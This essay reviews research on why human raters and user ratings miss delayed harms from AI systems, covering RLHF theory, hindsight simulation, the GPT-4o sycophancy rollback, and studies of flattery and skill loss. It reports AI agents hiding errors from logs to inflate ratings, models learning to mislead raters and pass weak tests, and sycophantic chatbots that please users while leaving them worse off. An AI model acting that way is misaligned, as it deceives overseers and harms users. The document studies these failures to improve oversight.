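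For the headphones advice, a company might use a model to predict users' finances a year later from their satisfaction in the first week. If satisfied users in its old records were usually better off, perhaps because people with spare money enjoy shopping more, the model would predict that the friendlier answer improves people's finances. The number of instalment plans each user opens in the first month would probably give a better warning, because the advice leads to late fees through those plans. But the company would collect that number only if someone already suspected that the advice could get people into debt.

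## Experiments on the raters who train AI models

A harm that raters overlook can become more common during training, because training searches for answers that score well.

### How training enlarges a blind spot

Suppose 1 in 100 of a chatbot's possible answers contains a harm that raters overlook, and that the harmful part makes the answer more appealing, as the line about treats does. If the company generates 50 answers and keeps the one raters like best, there is a 39% chance that the batch contains a harmful answer, which the raters then prefer. With 200 answers, the chance is 87%. RLHF adjusts the chatbot instead of picking from a batch, but the effect is similar because it makes high-scoring answers more likely.

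This happens only if the harm comes with something raters like. If the harm had no effect on ratings, the winning answer would be harmful 1% of the time, however many answers the company generated. If raters noticed the harm and marked it down, the winning answer would almost never be harmful.

Slight, delayed harms often come with something raters like, because the appeal is immediate while the harm comes later. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that raters who compare two responses within a single session reward agreement and validation, even when these leave the user worse off in the longer run. This is an argument about incentives, so it needs evidence about which harms raters miss and how training responds to those misses.

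### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically what RLHF does when raters can't see everything an AI system has done. Earlier theory assumed they could. If they can, and if they choose as a standard model of human choice predicts, enough comparisons reveal what they value well enough to identify the best behaviour.

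One of their examples is an AI agent that tries to install some software and fails. The agent can leave the error message in the log or redirect it so that the log looks clean. A rater who sees a clean log can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never touched the system. In the theory, the rater scores what they saw by averaging over what might have happened:

score = Σ (probability of each possible history, given what the rater saw) × (value of that history)

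Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 and an untouched system 0. Two agents both fail to install a program, but one hides the error from its log. A rater who sees the error gives −5. A rater who sees the clean log, and thinks there is a 20% chance that it hides a failure, gives −1. Training will therefore reinforce the behaviour of the agent that hid the error.

Lang and colleagues proved that if the behaviour with the highest scores isn't truly the best, it must have at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, the system makes raters overestimate its work more than the best behaviour would. In overjustification, it corrects raters who underestimate its work, but does the task less well as a result. Scott Emmons, who worked on the theory, illustrates both with childhood chores in AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child who sweeps dirt under the couch is inflating, while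 one who keeps carrying the broom through the living room, where the parents are trying to watch television, is overjustifying. An AI system can develop either fault without understanding its raters, because trial and error is enough to find what they reward.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, so it doesn't predict how common these faults are. Developers who know exactly what raters can't see can sometimes correct for it, but in other cases no amount of feedback would reveal what the raters value. The theory also concerns hidden facts about the present. Later research tested whether training misleads real people, and extended the idea to outcomes that nobody can see yet.

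### Raters with three or ten minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. In one task, 35 people saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run tests. The raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

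| Task, and what RLHF rewarded | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences of chatbot users | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

RLHF raised raters' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed the share of outputs that were correct. In the first row, raters ended up with an error rate above the 50% they would get by guessing. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the later model's outputs (558 seconds on average instead of 540), so they weren't trying less hard.

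The programming task shows how a gap in raters' checking can carry over into training. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all simple. Wen and colleagues therefore imitated raters by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. After training, the model's faulty programs often passed every test that raters wrote. In one example, such a program passed 27% of the benchmark's full set of tests, while the earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58%. The worse program was more convincing because the raters' tests didn't cover its faults.

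However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since found serious problems with the training. Their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports that the code cut the passages off very early. In 86–88% of cases, the part that remained didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the passage at all. Training could therefore do little to make the answers more accurate, but could still make them more persuasive. The programming task was less affected, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

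Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the second row of the table with full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw reward hacking, in which the reward rises while correctness falls. When they went back to the shortened passages and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but the reward hacking didn't return, so the missing text doesn't fully explain it. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real raters can't check long documents either.

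The critique includes a rerun of only one of the three set-ups and no new tests with people. It gives no reason to think that Wen and colleagues mismeasured their raters, who did approve more wrong outputs after the models were trained. But the critique does show that the experiment is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF, with adequate information, produces models that mislead people.

For distant harms, the faulty set-up may be more realistic than the corrected one. A reward model that scores headphones advice has no data on next year's late fees, much as the one in the experiment had no passage to check. In both cases, training can reward an answer only for how good it sounds. The comparison isn't exact, because general knowledge about instalment plans gives some idea of the fees but couldn't supply the plot of a missing story. The raters also missed errors that were already in front of them,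 so the experiment tested whether people notice faults under time pressure, not whether they can predict consequences.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

More time wouldn't let a rater look up a late fee that nobody has paid yet. Liang and colleagues therefore proposed RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), which shows raters simulated outcomes before they give a rating. They call what the rater expects straight after the conversation the foresight value, and contrast it with a hindsight value based on the simulation. In simplified form:

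foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s)

hindsight value = Σ P(s) × U(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as a television that does or doesn't play 3D films, and U(s) is how well the user's decision turns out in that state. After the conversation, b(s) is the rater's probability for that state, and P(s) is the simulator's.

The chatbot's words can change b(s), so training can raise the foresight value by making people more optimistic. If the developers keep the conversation out of the simulator's instructions, the words can't change P(s) and can affect the hindsight value only by changing what the user decides to do, which is the effect good advice is supposed to have.

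In one of Liang and colleagues' test cases, a simulated customer wanted the cheapest television that could play 3D films. The shop had sets at $1,807, $1,475 and $953. The chatbot's product list described the first two as able to play 3D films but didn't specify whether the third could. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that all three could, and the customer bought the $953 set. A chatbot trained with hindsight said the third set's 3D capability wasn't specified, and the customer bought the $1,475 set.

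To compare the two kinds of feedback on these conversations, suppose a 3D set is worth $2,000 to the customer, an ordinary one is worth $500, and the cheapest set has a 30% chance of playing 3D films. The false claim makes the customer 95% sure that it plays them.

| Conversation and purchase | Expected gain just after the conversation | Average gain in the simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answer, $1,475 set | $525 | $525 |
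| False claim, $953 set | $972 | −$3 |

Raters who expect the gains in the first column will prefer the chatbot that made the false claim, but raters who see simulated outcomes will usually prefer the accurate one, because in 70% of the simulations the customer paid $953 for a set worth $500.

Liang and colleagues used a large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, as the customer, the rater and the simulator. The customer consulted chatbots at two shops and decided what to buy from each. The rater then chose the better service, either immediately or after learning how the purchases turned out. For each kind of advice, the researchers trained one of two much smaller models on 10,000 such comparisons.

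They measured the results by true utility, which is −1 if the customer buys something that lacks the required feature, 0 if the customer buys nothing, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. When one of the small models was trained on immediate ratings, average satisfaction was 0.97 and true utility was −0.71, both on a scale from −1 to 1. With hindsight training, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but true utility was higher, at 0.18.

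Those figures come from a method that keeps generating new answers and scoring them. When the researchers trained on a fixed set of comparisons instead, immediate ratings did less damage, and true utility was −0.51. This fits the idea that a wider search finds more of what raters miss, although the two methods differ in other ways.

The effects also reached beyond shopping. Before training, the other small model judged correctly 57% of the time whether an answer to a factual question was made up. After training on immediate ratings of shopping conversations, its accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, compared with 58% after hindsight training.

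### The study of 200 shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people. Each person received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a list of products with the features hidden. They could ask the chatbot about the feature and the price before deciding whether to buy, and then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

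| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

People at first gave almost the same ratings to a chatbot that usually left its customers with regrets as to one that usually didn't. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, people's initial satisfaction did not correlate significantly with how well they had actually done.

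Each person used only one chatbot, and people often judge better when they can compare two options. But comparison alone wouldn't have solved the problem, because the simulated rater had compared two shops in every round of the training that produced the misleading chatbot.

The first ratings were wrong because people lacked information. They knew which feature mattered, and their ratings fell as soon as they learned it was missing, so the study gives no reason to think they were careless or gave too little weight to the future. It is strong evidence that people can't predict an outcome from a conversation that misrepresents it, but much weaker evidence about whether they would notice an unexpected harm, because the researchers told them exactly what to look for and later told them whether they had got it.

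The feedback used in training also came from a language model, which might not judge as people do. To check, Liang and colleagues had 30 people compare the two shops in each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the language model every time. Ten agreements out of ten are encouraging but still consistent with disagreement in up to about a quarter of all scenarios. The majority judgment of 30 people also varies less than the judgment of a single rater.

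The delay was artificial too, since most people finished the study in about five minutes and nobody had to use the television. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used real delays. For two weeks, eight people used a browser extension that prompted them to rate a chatbot conversation, then to rate it again after the extension detected a related event, such as a booking confirmation following a conversation about travel. Of 182 conversations, 71 received a second rating. Trust changed significantly, mostly downwards, which people attributed to checking other sources or reconsidering their options. With eight people, several kinds of rating and a p-value of 0.045, this change could easily be chance. The study does show that researchers can collect hindsight feedback on real decisions, at least when the outcome arrives within days.

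### Harms that hindsight can miss

Hindsight feedback may work much less well for a slight harm than for an obvious failure, such as a television without the one feature its buyer asked for. One of Liang and colleagues' examples suggests why. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model did, and the customer bought it. The simulated outcome covered only the product the customer had bought, so it would have shown a dishwasher with adjustable racks and no sign that the customer had overpaid by $180. To notice the overpayment, the rater would also have needed to know about the $770 model.

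Improbable harms are hard to detect even when a simulator shows the rater one future for each answer. Suppose again that 1% of users fall behind on their payments after reading the plainer headphones answer, and 1.1% after reading the friendlier one. In 10,000 comparisons, about 100 simulated users will fall behind after the plainer answer and 110 after the friendlier one, but chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 14. In 98% of the comparisons, neither simulated user falls behind, and the rater will presumably choose the friendlier answer as before.

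A company could instead show raters a summary of 100,000 simulated users, with 1,000 late payers after one answer and 1,100 after the other. This would give raters the right information only if the simulator could estimate both late-payment rates almost exactly, because they differ by only about 0.01 SD. In Vivalt's test of AI forecasts, GPT-6 Astra's median error was about five times that difference.

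Slow harms may also arrive after the simulation stops. Liang and colleagues prove that with enough simulated steps, a rater's choices approach those of someone who has seen the whole future. If the simulation covers N steps after the conversation, the error in comparing two policies is at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (r_max − r_min) ÷ (1 − γ)

where γ is the share of its weight that an outcome keeps with each further step of delay, and r_max and r_min are the best and worst outcomes possible in a single step. As a share of the largest difference there could be between two policies, this limit is γᴺ⁺¹. If each step is a month and outcomes lose 1% of their weight per month, a simulation of one year leaves a possible error of 88%. Reducing it to 5% would take about 25 years of simulated life.

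If outcomes lose 10% of their weight per month, the same one-year simulation limits the possible error to 25%. This limit is lower because late harms count for less; the simulation doesn't reveal any more of them. The theorem therefore offers little reassurance about short simulations to anyone who thinks a harm in ten years matters nearly as much as one today.

It also misses any harm that the simulator leaves out. A simulator that never produces late fees will make the friendlier answer look harmless, even if it runs for 25 simulated years. Liang and colleagues point out that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulator's beliefs, because its answers can't affect them. Training therefore doesn't reward false promises, but it can still lead the chatbot to steer users towards choices that the simulator wrongly models as safe. If the simulator treats every instalment plan as paid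 on time, advice to use instalments will keep scoring well, and the simulator will miss the same harm that the rater missed.

Ordinary inaccuracy seems to matter less. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulator with the small model they were training, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. But the simulator's task was easy: it had to determine whether a product met a stated requirement. The test shows that hindsight training can tolerate some mistakes about a known kind of outcome, but it did not examine what happens when a whole kind of harm is missing from the simulation.

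### Scoring outcomes instead of approval

Instead of relying on a rater or a simulator, developers could wait to see what happens. In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that developers should train AI systems on outcomes wherever they can observe them. Developers would score a business plan by whether it produced a viable business, and medical advice by whether it improved the patient's health. Where they can't observe the outcome, they would use measures that correlate with it. In either case, they would choose the measure before seeing any results.

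Kazeev and Phan's main reason is that flattery can raise a rating but can't make a business viable. An outcome measure can still be gamed, but only through the gap between the outcome and how developers measure it. They also warn that a small tendency to tell people what they want to hear could, across billions of conversations, reduce how much accurate information a society has.

Kazeev and Phan recognise that training on outcomes can reward helpful lies. Exaggerating how well a treatment works may persuade patients to keep taking it, which improves their health and therefore the score. A chatbot scored on late fees might tell users that a single instalment plan will ruin their credit. They would therefore make honesty a requirement for any acceptable answer rather than a goal to weigh against the outcome.

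Someone must also decide which outcome counts. Kazeev and Phan choose it based on the user's goal, which makes sense for a business plan. But the user in the headphones case wanted help with a purchase and didn't mention debt, so a measure based on that goal might record whether the user was happy with the headphones and leave out the fees.

The greatest difficulty with distant harms is that their outcomes arrive too late. Kazeev and Phan accept that scarce outcome data is a problem and an open research question. A company that wanted to train on late fees would have to follow hundreds of thousands of users and wait a year for each round of results, and might have replaced the chatbot by then. A harm like the cancer caused by DES would take longer to appear than most AI companies have existed.

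Early measures shorten the wait, but they become less reliable when a company trains on them. The number of instalment plans a user opens in the first month may predict late fees well in old records. If training rewards advice that keeps this number low, the chatbot may start recommending credit cards instead. Users would then open fewer plans but owe just as much, so the measure would no longer predict who gets into financial trouble.

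Another approach is to replay past events whose outcomes are already known, so that an AI agent can learn from weeks of outcomes without waiting weeks for them. *ReLiveGym* (2026) tests agents on replays of real weeks. After each simulated day, the agent receives a record of its earlier commitments, what happened, and statistics such as its number of false alarms. In another version, three agents start in parallel, and the system accepts each day's commitments only from the agent with the best results so far.

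Replays work best when the agent's task is to predict events that would have happened anyway. They are less useful for learning what an action causes, because the records show only what followed the actions people took. Like the older records behind a surrogate index, replays can't reveal a harm that nobody has recorded yet. A replay of the 1950s built today could train an AI system not to recommend DES because of the cancer it caused, but a replay built from the records available in 1960 could not.

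## Deployed AI assistants: users' ratings and later outcomes

Companies that run chatbots also collect ratings from users, usually as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A user who asks about headphones knows more about their own finances than any rater does, and will pay the late fees themselves. But a user who rates the answer right after reading it does so a year before any fees arrive. If users can foresee what will happen to them, they should give lower ratings to answers that will leave them worse off.

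### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

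The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the sycophancy worse.

Before releasing the GPT‑4o update, OpenAI ran automated tests, which generally looked good, and gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the users' approval instead. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. In its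 first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The episode is good evidence that users' approval can be misleading, and that people who read answers closely can notice a fault that doesn't show up in ratings. It is much weaker evidence about distant harms, because OpenAI did not report any later outcomes for users and the fault became obvious within two days. The explanation is the company's own early assessment, which gives no figures for the ratings. Because several changes were introduced together, nobody can tell how much the new signal contributed.

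The testers were right this time, but that doesn't show they can reliably tell bad updates from good ones, because OpenAI doesn't report how often they feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. The company has since committed to blocking releases based on such impressions, even when tests with users look good. In effect, it now needs less evidence of a problem to block a release, so it will probably also hold back some good updates.

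### Conversations that may weaken users' judgment

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar conflict between approval and benefit in everyday use of Claude. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team searched for conversations that could lead users to believe something false, hand over their moral judgments to Claude, or let it make decisions that should reflect their own values. Each conversation was graded from "none" to "severe" for each risk. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic counted as mild, and confirming a user's delusion about a government plot as severe.

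The sample was 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A severe risk of false beliefs, the most common of the three, appeared in 0.076% of them, or about 1 in 1,300. A person reading 50 conversations at random would have about a 4% chance of seeing such a conversation, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. Moderate and severe risks were concentrated in personal subjects. They appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1% of those about software.

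These figures describe conversations that could do harm. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Both are probably underestimates, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

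The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations with signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs, but those with signs that users had acted against their own values received a thumbs-up much less often than average.

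This is to be expected if users' ratings reflect only what they know at the time. A user who has sent a message and watched it damage a relationship is rating with hindsight, while one who now believes in a conspiracy has not found out that anything is wrong. The contrast is partly circular, though, because the researchers often identified distorted actions from users' expressions of regret, and people who say they regret taking advice are unlikely to praise it.

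The above-average ratings are also only a correlation. Users chose which conversations to rate, and people who go to a chatbot for reassurance may like chatbots more than other users do. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less accommodating answer. Claude itself graded the conversations. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

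High user ratings for answers that encourage harmful deference would matter most if training made such answers more common. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 invented prompts designed to draw out that behaviour. Claude wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and a preference model (a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers) picked the best. Letting it choose from more answers made little difference to how often the winning answer encouraged the user to defer. On these prompts, the preference model neither amplified nor reduced the problem much, whereas raw user ratings might have amplified it.

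### Flattering advice after a quarrel

Only an experiment can show whether a chatbot's agreement changes what people think and how they rate the chatbot. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total.

Cheng and colleagues first measured how much existing models flatter users. Eleven models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members ask whether they were in the wrong. Other members had decided in every case that the poster was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

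In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified for one randomly chosen group, and as unreasonable and unjustified for the other. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales.

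| Question | Effect of the approving chatbot, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Was I in the right? | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Am I willing to repair the relationship? | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| How good were the chatbot's answers? | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Would I use it again for this? | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute where forum members had found them at fault, and read a single reply. Approving replies reduced willingness to repair the relationship by 28% and 21%, compared with 10% in the live conversations. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. Participants who were told that a human wrote the reply rated it more highly, but approval changed their view of the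 dispute about as much as it did for those who thought an AI wrote it.

People therefore preferred the chatbot that made them less willing to make peace. It is less certain that this left them worse off. Cheng and colleagues asked for ambiguous quarrels in the live experiment, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. There was also no neutral chatbot for comparison, because test readers often took neutral replies as approval. This means part of the difference could come from the critical chatbot making people too contrite. The experiments also measured intentions immediately after the advice, so they can't show whether anybody's friendship or marriage suffered.

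User ratings have a weakness that better foresight would not fix, because the other person in the quarrel never rates the chatbot. The approving answers mentioned that person and their point of view less often, so a user who was delighted with the advice may have known little about how it affected anyone else.

Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained conversations with AI, one by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues and one by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues. Neither trial found a discernible long-term benefit to users' psychological or social well-being. In Luettgau's trial, people readily followed the chatbot's personal advice, so their willingness to act on it was a poor predictor of whether it would help them.

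### Skills that people may lose

An assistant can also earn good ratings for doing a task well while its user slowly gets worse at doing it alone. This loss of skill is hard to establish. People often do worse without a tool they are used to, and Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* that such a drop may only reflect the tool's absence. Someone who adds slowly without a calculator, for example, may be no worse at arithmetic than before they owned one. To show a loss of skill, researchers have to compare people's unaided performance with what it would have been if they had never used the AI.

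A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* comes fairly close to this. It studied doctors who had begun to use AI routinely to help them find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies performed without AI, doctors detected adenomas less often after the technology arrived than before. Since neither set of examinations used AI, its absence can't by itself explain the fall.

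The study was observational, however, so the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. Once doctors had a choice, they might have examined different kinds of patients without AI. Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but become less vigilant, which might be easier to reverse.

Individual doctors would find such a decline very hard to notice, because they don't see the adenomas they miss and any resulting cancer may take years to appear. By the usual sample-size formula, confirming that a doctor's detection rate had fallen from 30% to 25% would take about 1,250 colonoscopies from each period. A doctor asked to rate the AI would probably judge it by the adenomas it had pointed out.

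Classroom experiments offer stronger evidence about cause and effect, because the researchers decide which students get help from AI. In an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and others, described by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, unrestricted AI help greatly improved students' mathematics practice but appeared to lower their marks in a later exam taken without AI, though that loss is statistically fragile. A second version of the tutor, which guided students instead of simply answering, also greatly improved their practice but made no detectable difference to their exam marks. In another study, people who had practised writing with AI wrote better without it afterwards. The two studies differ in subject, students and how the AI helped, so comparing them can't show why only one found a lasting gain.

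A single period of AI use can both help and harm the same people. In one experiment, medical trainees who had received AI advice later repeated the AI's systematic error in cases they judged alone, but were slightly more accurate in cases where the AI had been right. Averaging their scores across all cases could have hidden both effects.

None of this suggests that students could tell from a good practice session how much they were learning. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also cite an experiment in which AI improved people's answers to logic problems but left them poor at judging how well they had done. A student who gives the tutor a thumbs-up after finishing the homework knows the homework is right but hasn't yet seen an exam result.

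### The case for long-horizon alignment

Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) that these problems have a common source. AI companies train chatbots on signals of immediate satisfaction and assume that what users prefer in the moment will benefit them later. The paper calls this alignment myopia. It reviews research on thinking, relationships, emotions, and identity and agency, and argues that in each area the benefits of AI arrive during the conversation, where ratings can record them, while the harms build up afterwards. For example, a companion that never disagrees may relieve a user's loneliness today but make other people seem more tiring later. The paper cites a 2026 paper by Lujain Ibrahim and others, which reports that sycophantic AI made human company feel more effortful and less satisfying over time.

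Some researchers want developers to train and test chatbots on evidence gathered over days, months and years. They also warn against repeating a mistake made by social media companies. Those companies realised that clicks were a poor guide to what people valued and moved to longer-term measures, but they usually measured whether people kept coming back, which people also do when they are addicted.

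*Position* proposes, more specifically, that companies offer at least one optional mode that they train and test for long-term well-being. Users could choose whether the chatbot carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them. The paper's example is somebody who keeps asking for reassurance about a possible romance. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer every time, but weeks of such answers can delay an honest look at the relationship. A rater who saw only one of these answers would have no reason to mark it down.

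*Position* suggests three kinds of training signal. The first, which takes the fewest resources, scores each answer for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as encouraging the user to consider another person's perspective. The second takes more resources and trains a model to predict how a conversation will eventually turn out from its early part. The third takes the most and compares whole conversations by what users report later, such as how much regret they feel. The second method has the weaknesses of a surrogate index, so it would miss any harm that shows no sign in the early part of the conversation.

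Much of the evidence is correlational. Lonely people may seek out AI companions, in which case heavy users would be lonelier even if the companions helped. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to trace a long-term outcome to a particular model behaviour when so much else affects people's lives, and some of the social effects they describe are speculation. The experiments on flattery and tutoring avoid this problem, but only for effects that appear soon after people use a chatbot, not for a decline in friendship or independence over several years. The tutoring experiments also give no reason to assume that long-term effects will usually be bad.

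Paternalism is a more serious worry, since a company that trains a chatbot to serve people's long-term interests has to decide what those interests are. *Position* proposes letting users choose the mode, having the chatbot justify its disagreements in terms of the user's own goals, and allowing users to overrule it. It concedes that default settings and labels would still steer people. Making the mode optional avoids most of the coercion but reaches fewer of the people it is meant for, because someone who has not noticed that reassurance is harming them has little reason to switch it off.

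People may also foresee a later harm and decide that the benefit outweighs it. Sharma and colleagues don't regard it as a loss of power over one's life when sailors rely on satellite navigation and forget how to steer by the stars. Likewise, a manager who lets a chatbot write routine emails may expect to become a worse writer and not mind.

This defence works only when people know what they are choosing. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair", which suggests that many did not realise they were giving up accuracy for comfort. The defence also fails when the harm falls on somebody else, such as a colonoscopy patient whose doctor becomes less vigilant.

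### Attempts to measure effects on users

Outcomes can take years to appear, so some researchers instead test whether chatbots behave in ways that experts expect to help or harm people. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) may be the largest such attempt so far. It has 809 measures, drawn from 26 existing benchmarks, that cover psychological, physical and social effects. One language model plays a teenager or an adult and talks to the chatbot for six turns, and another judges whether the chatbot did something beneficial or avoided something harmful. In learning, for instance, a chatbot does better if it guides a student towards an answer than if it does the work for them.

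The team tested ten leading models in 48,540 conversations, or six per measure for each model. The models showed the beneficial behaviour in 68.7% of tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. The experts' majority verdict matched the AI judge's in 83.3% of the conversations they reviewed. Cohen's kappa was 0.667, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

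The benchmark's scenarios put pressure on the chatbot to misbehave, which ordinary conversations rarely do, so a 53.1% score doesn't mean that chatbots harm people in nearly half of their conversations. The benchmark also doesn't measure effects on people. It relies on experts having correctly predicted which behaviours do harm. It can apply their predictions to far more conversations than they could read, but it can't detect a harm that none of them has thought of. Six turns are also too few for harms that take weeks of reassurance to develop.

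Following real users would avoid these problems, and *Position* recommends asking volunteers how they are doing days or weeks after a conversation. It acknowledges that the replies would be sparse and possibly biased, and that companies would have to protect privacy. But it argues that companies already optimise for measures such as engagement, which may affect people's lives just as much without anybody checking.

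Even following up with every user would reveal little about small harms if the company only repeated the thumbs-up question. Suppose 100,000 people read each of the headphones answers, and 82,000 like the friendlier one while 80,000 like the plainer one. A year later, 1,100 readers of the friendlier answer and 1,000 readers of the plainer one have fallen behind on their payments. Even if all of these readers had given a thumbs-up and now withdraw it, the friendlier answer still leads by 80,900 to 79,000. The company would have to ask how much the readers who fell behind had lost to find out whether the harm to 100 more people outweighs the enjoyment of 2,000 more.

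## Human review of long-running AI agents

People who review an AI agent's work have one advantage over people who rate a chatbot, which is that the agent usually leaves a record of what it did. That record may already contain evidence of a harm that is months away. But it can be hundreds of steps long, and every step can look reasonable.

### A sensible step that misleads a study

Suppose a lender asks an agent to find out what share of its customers fall behind on instalment plans. The agent opens 10,000 customer records and finds that 2,000 have no income entered. Its statistical software can't use incomplete records, so the agent drops them, analyses the rest and reports that 1% of customers fall behind. But customers with irregular earnings often leave the income question blank, and they miss more payments.

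| Records | Customers | Behind on payments | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete (kept) | 8,000 | 80 | 1% |
| Incomplete (dropped) | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |
| All | 10,000 | 180 | 1.8% |

The report is correct about customers who state their income, but the lender takes it to describe everyone. If the lender offers plans to another 100,000 similar people, it will expect 1,000 of them to fall behind, but about 1,800 will. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses dropped records as an example of a choice that may be reasonable but still needs the user's attention, because it changes the population that an analysis describes.

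A reviewer could miss this even without growing used to small steps, and there is little sound evidence that reviewers do. The reviewer has to notice one routine line, foresee that the incomes aren't missing at random, estimate how much they change the result, and decide whether the change matters. Unlike the headphones advice, though, this can be checked without waiting months. Counting the late payers among the dropped records would take a minute.

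Long records also produce many false alarms. Suppose a record has 200 steps, one of them harmful, and a reviewer catches 90% of harmful steps and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. The reviewer's d′ is about 3.3, but they will still raise an average of four false alarms per record, and fewer than one flag in five will be correct.

### How long the tasks are

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

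The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But an error as large as the typical difference in speed between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

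METR's tasks are also tidier than ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

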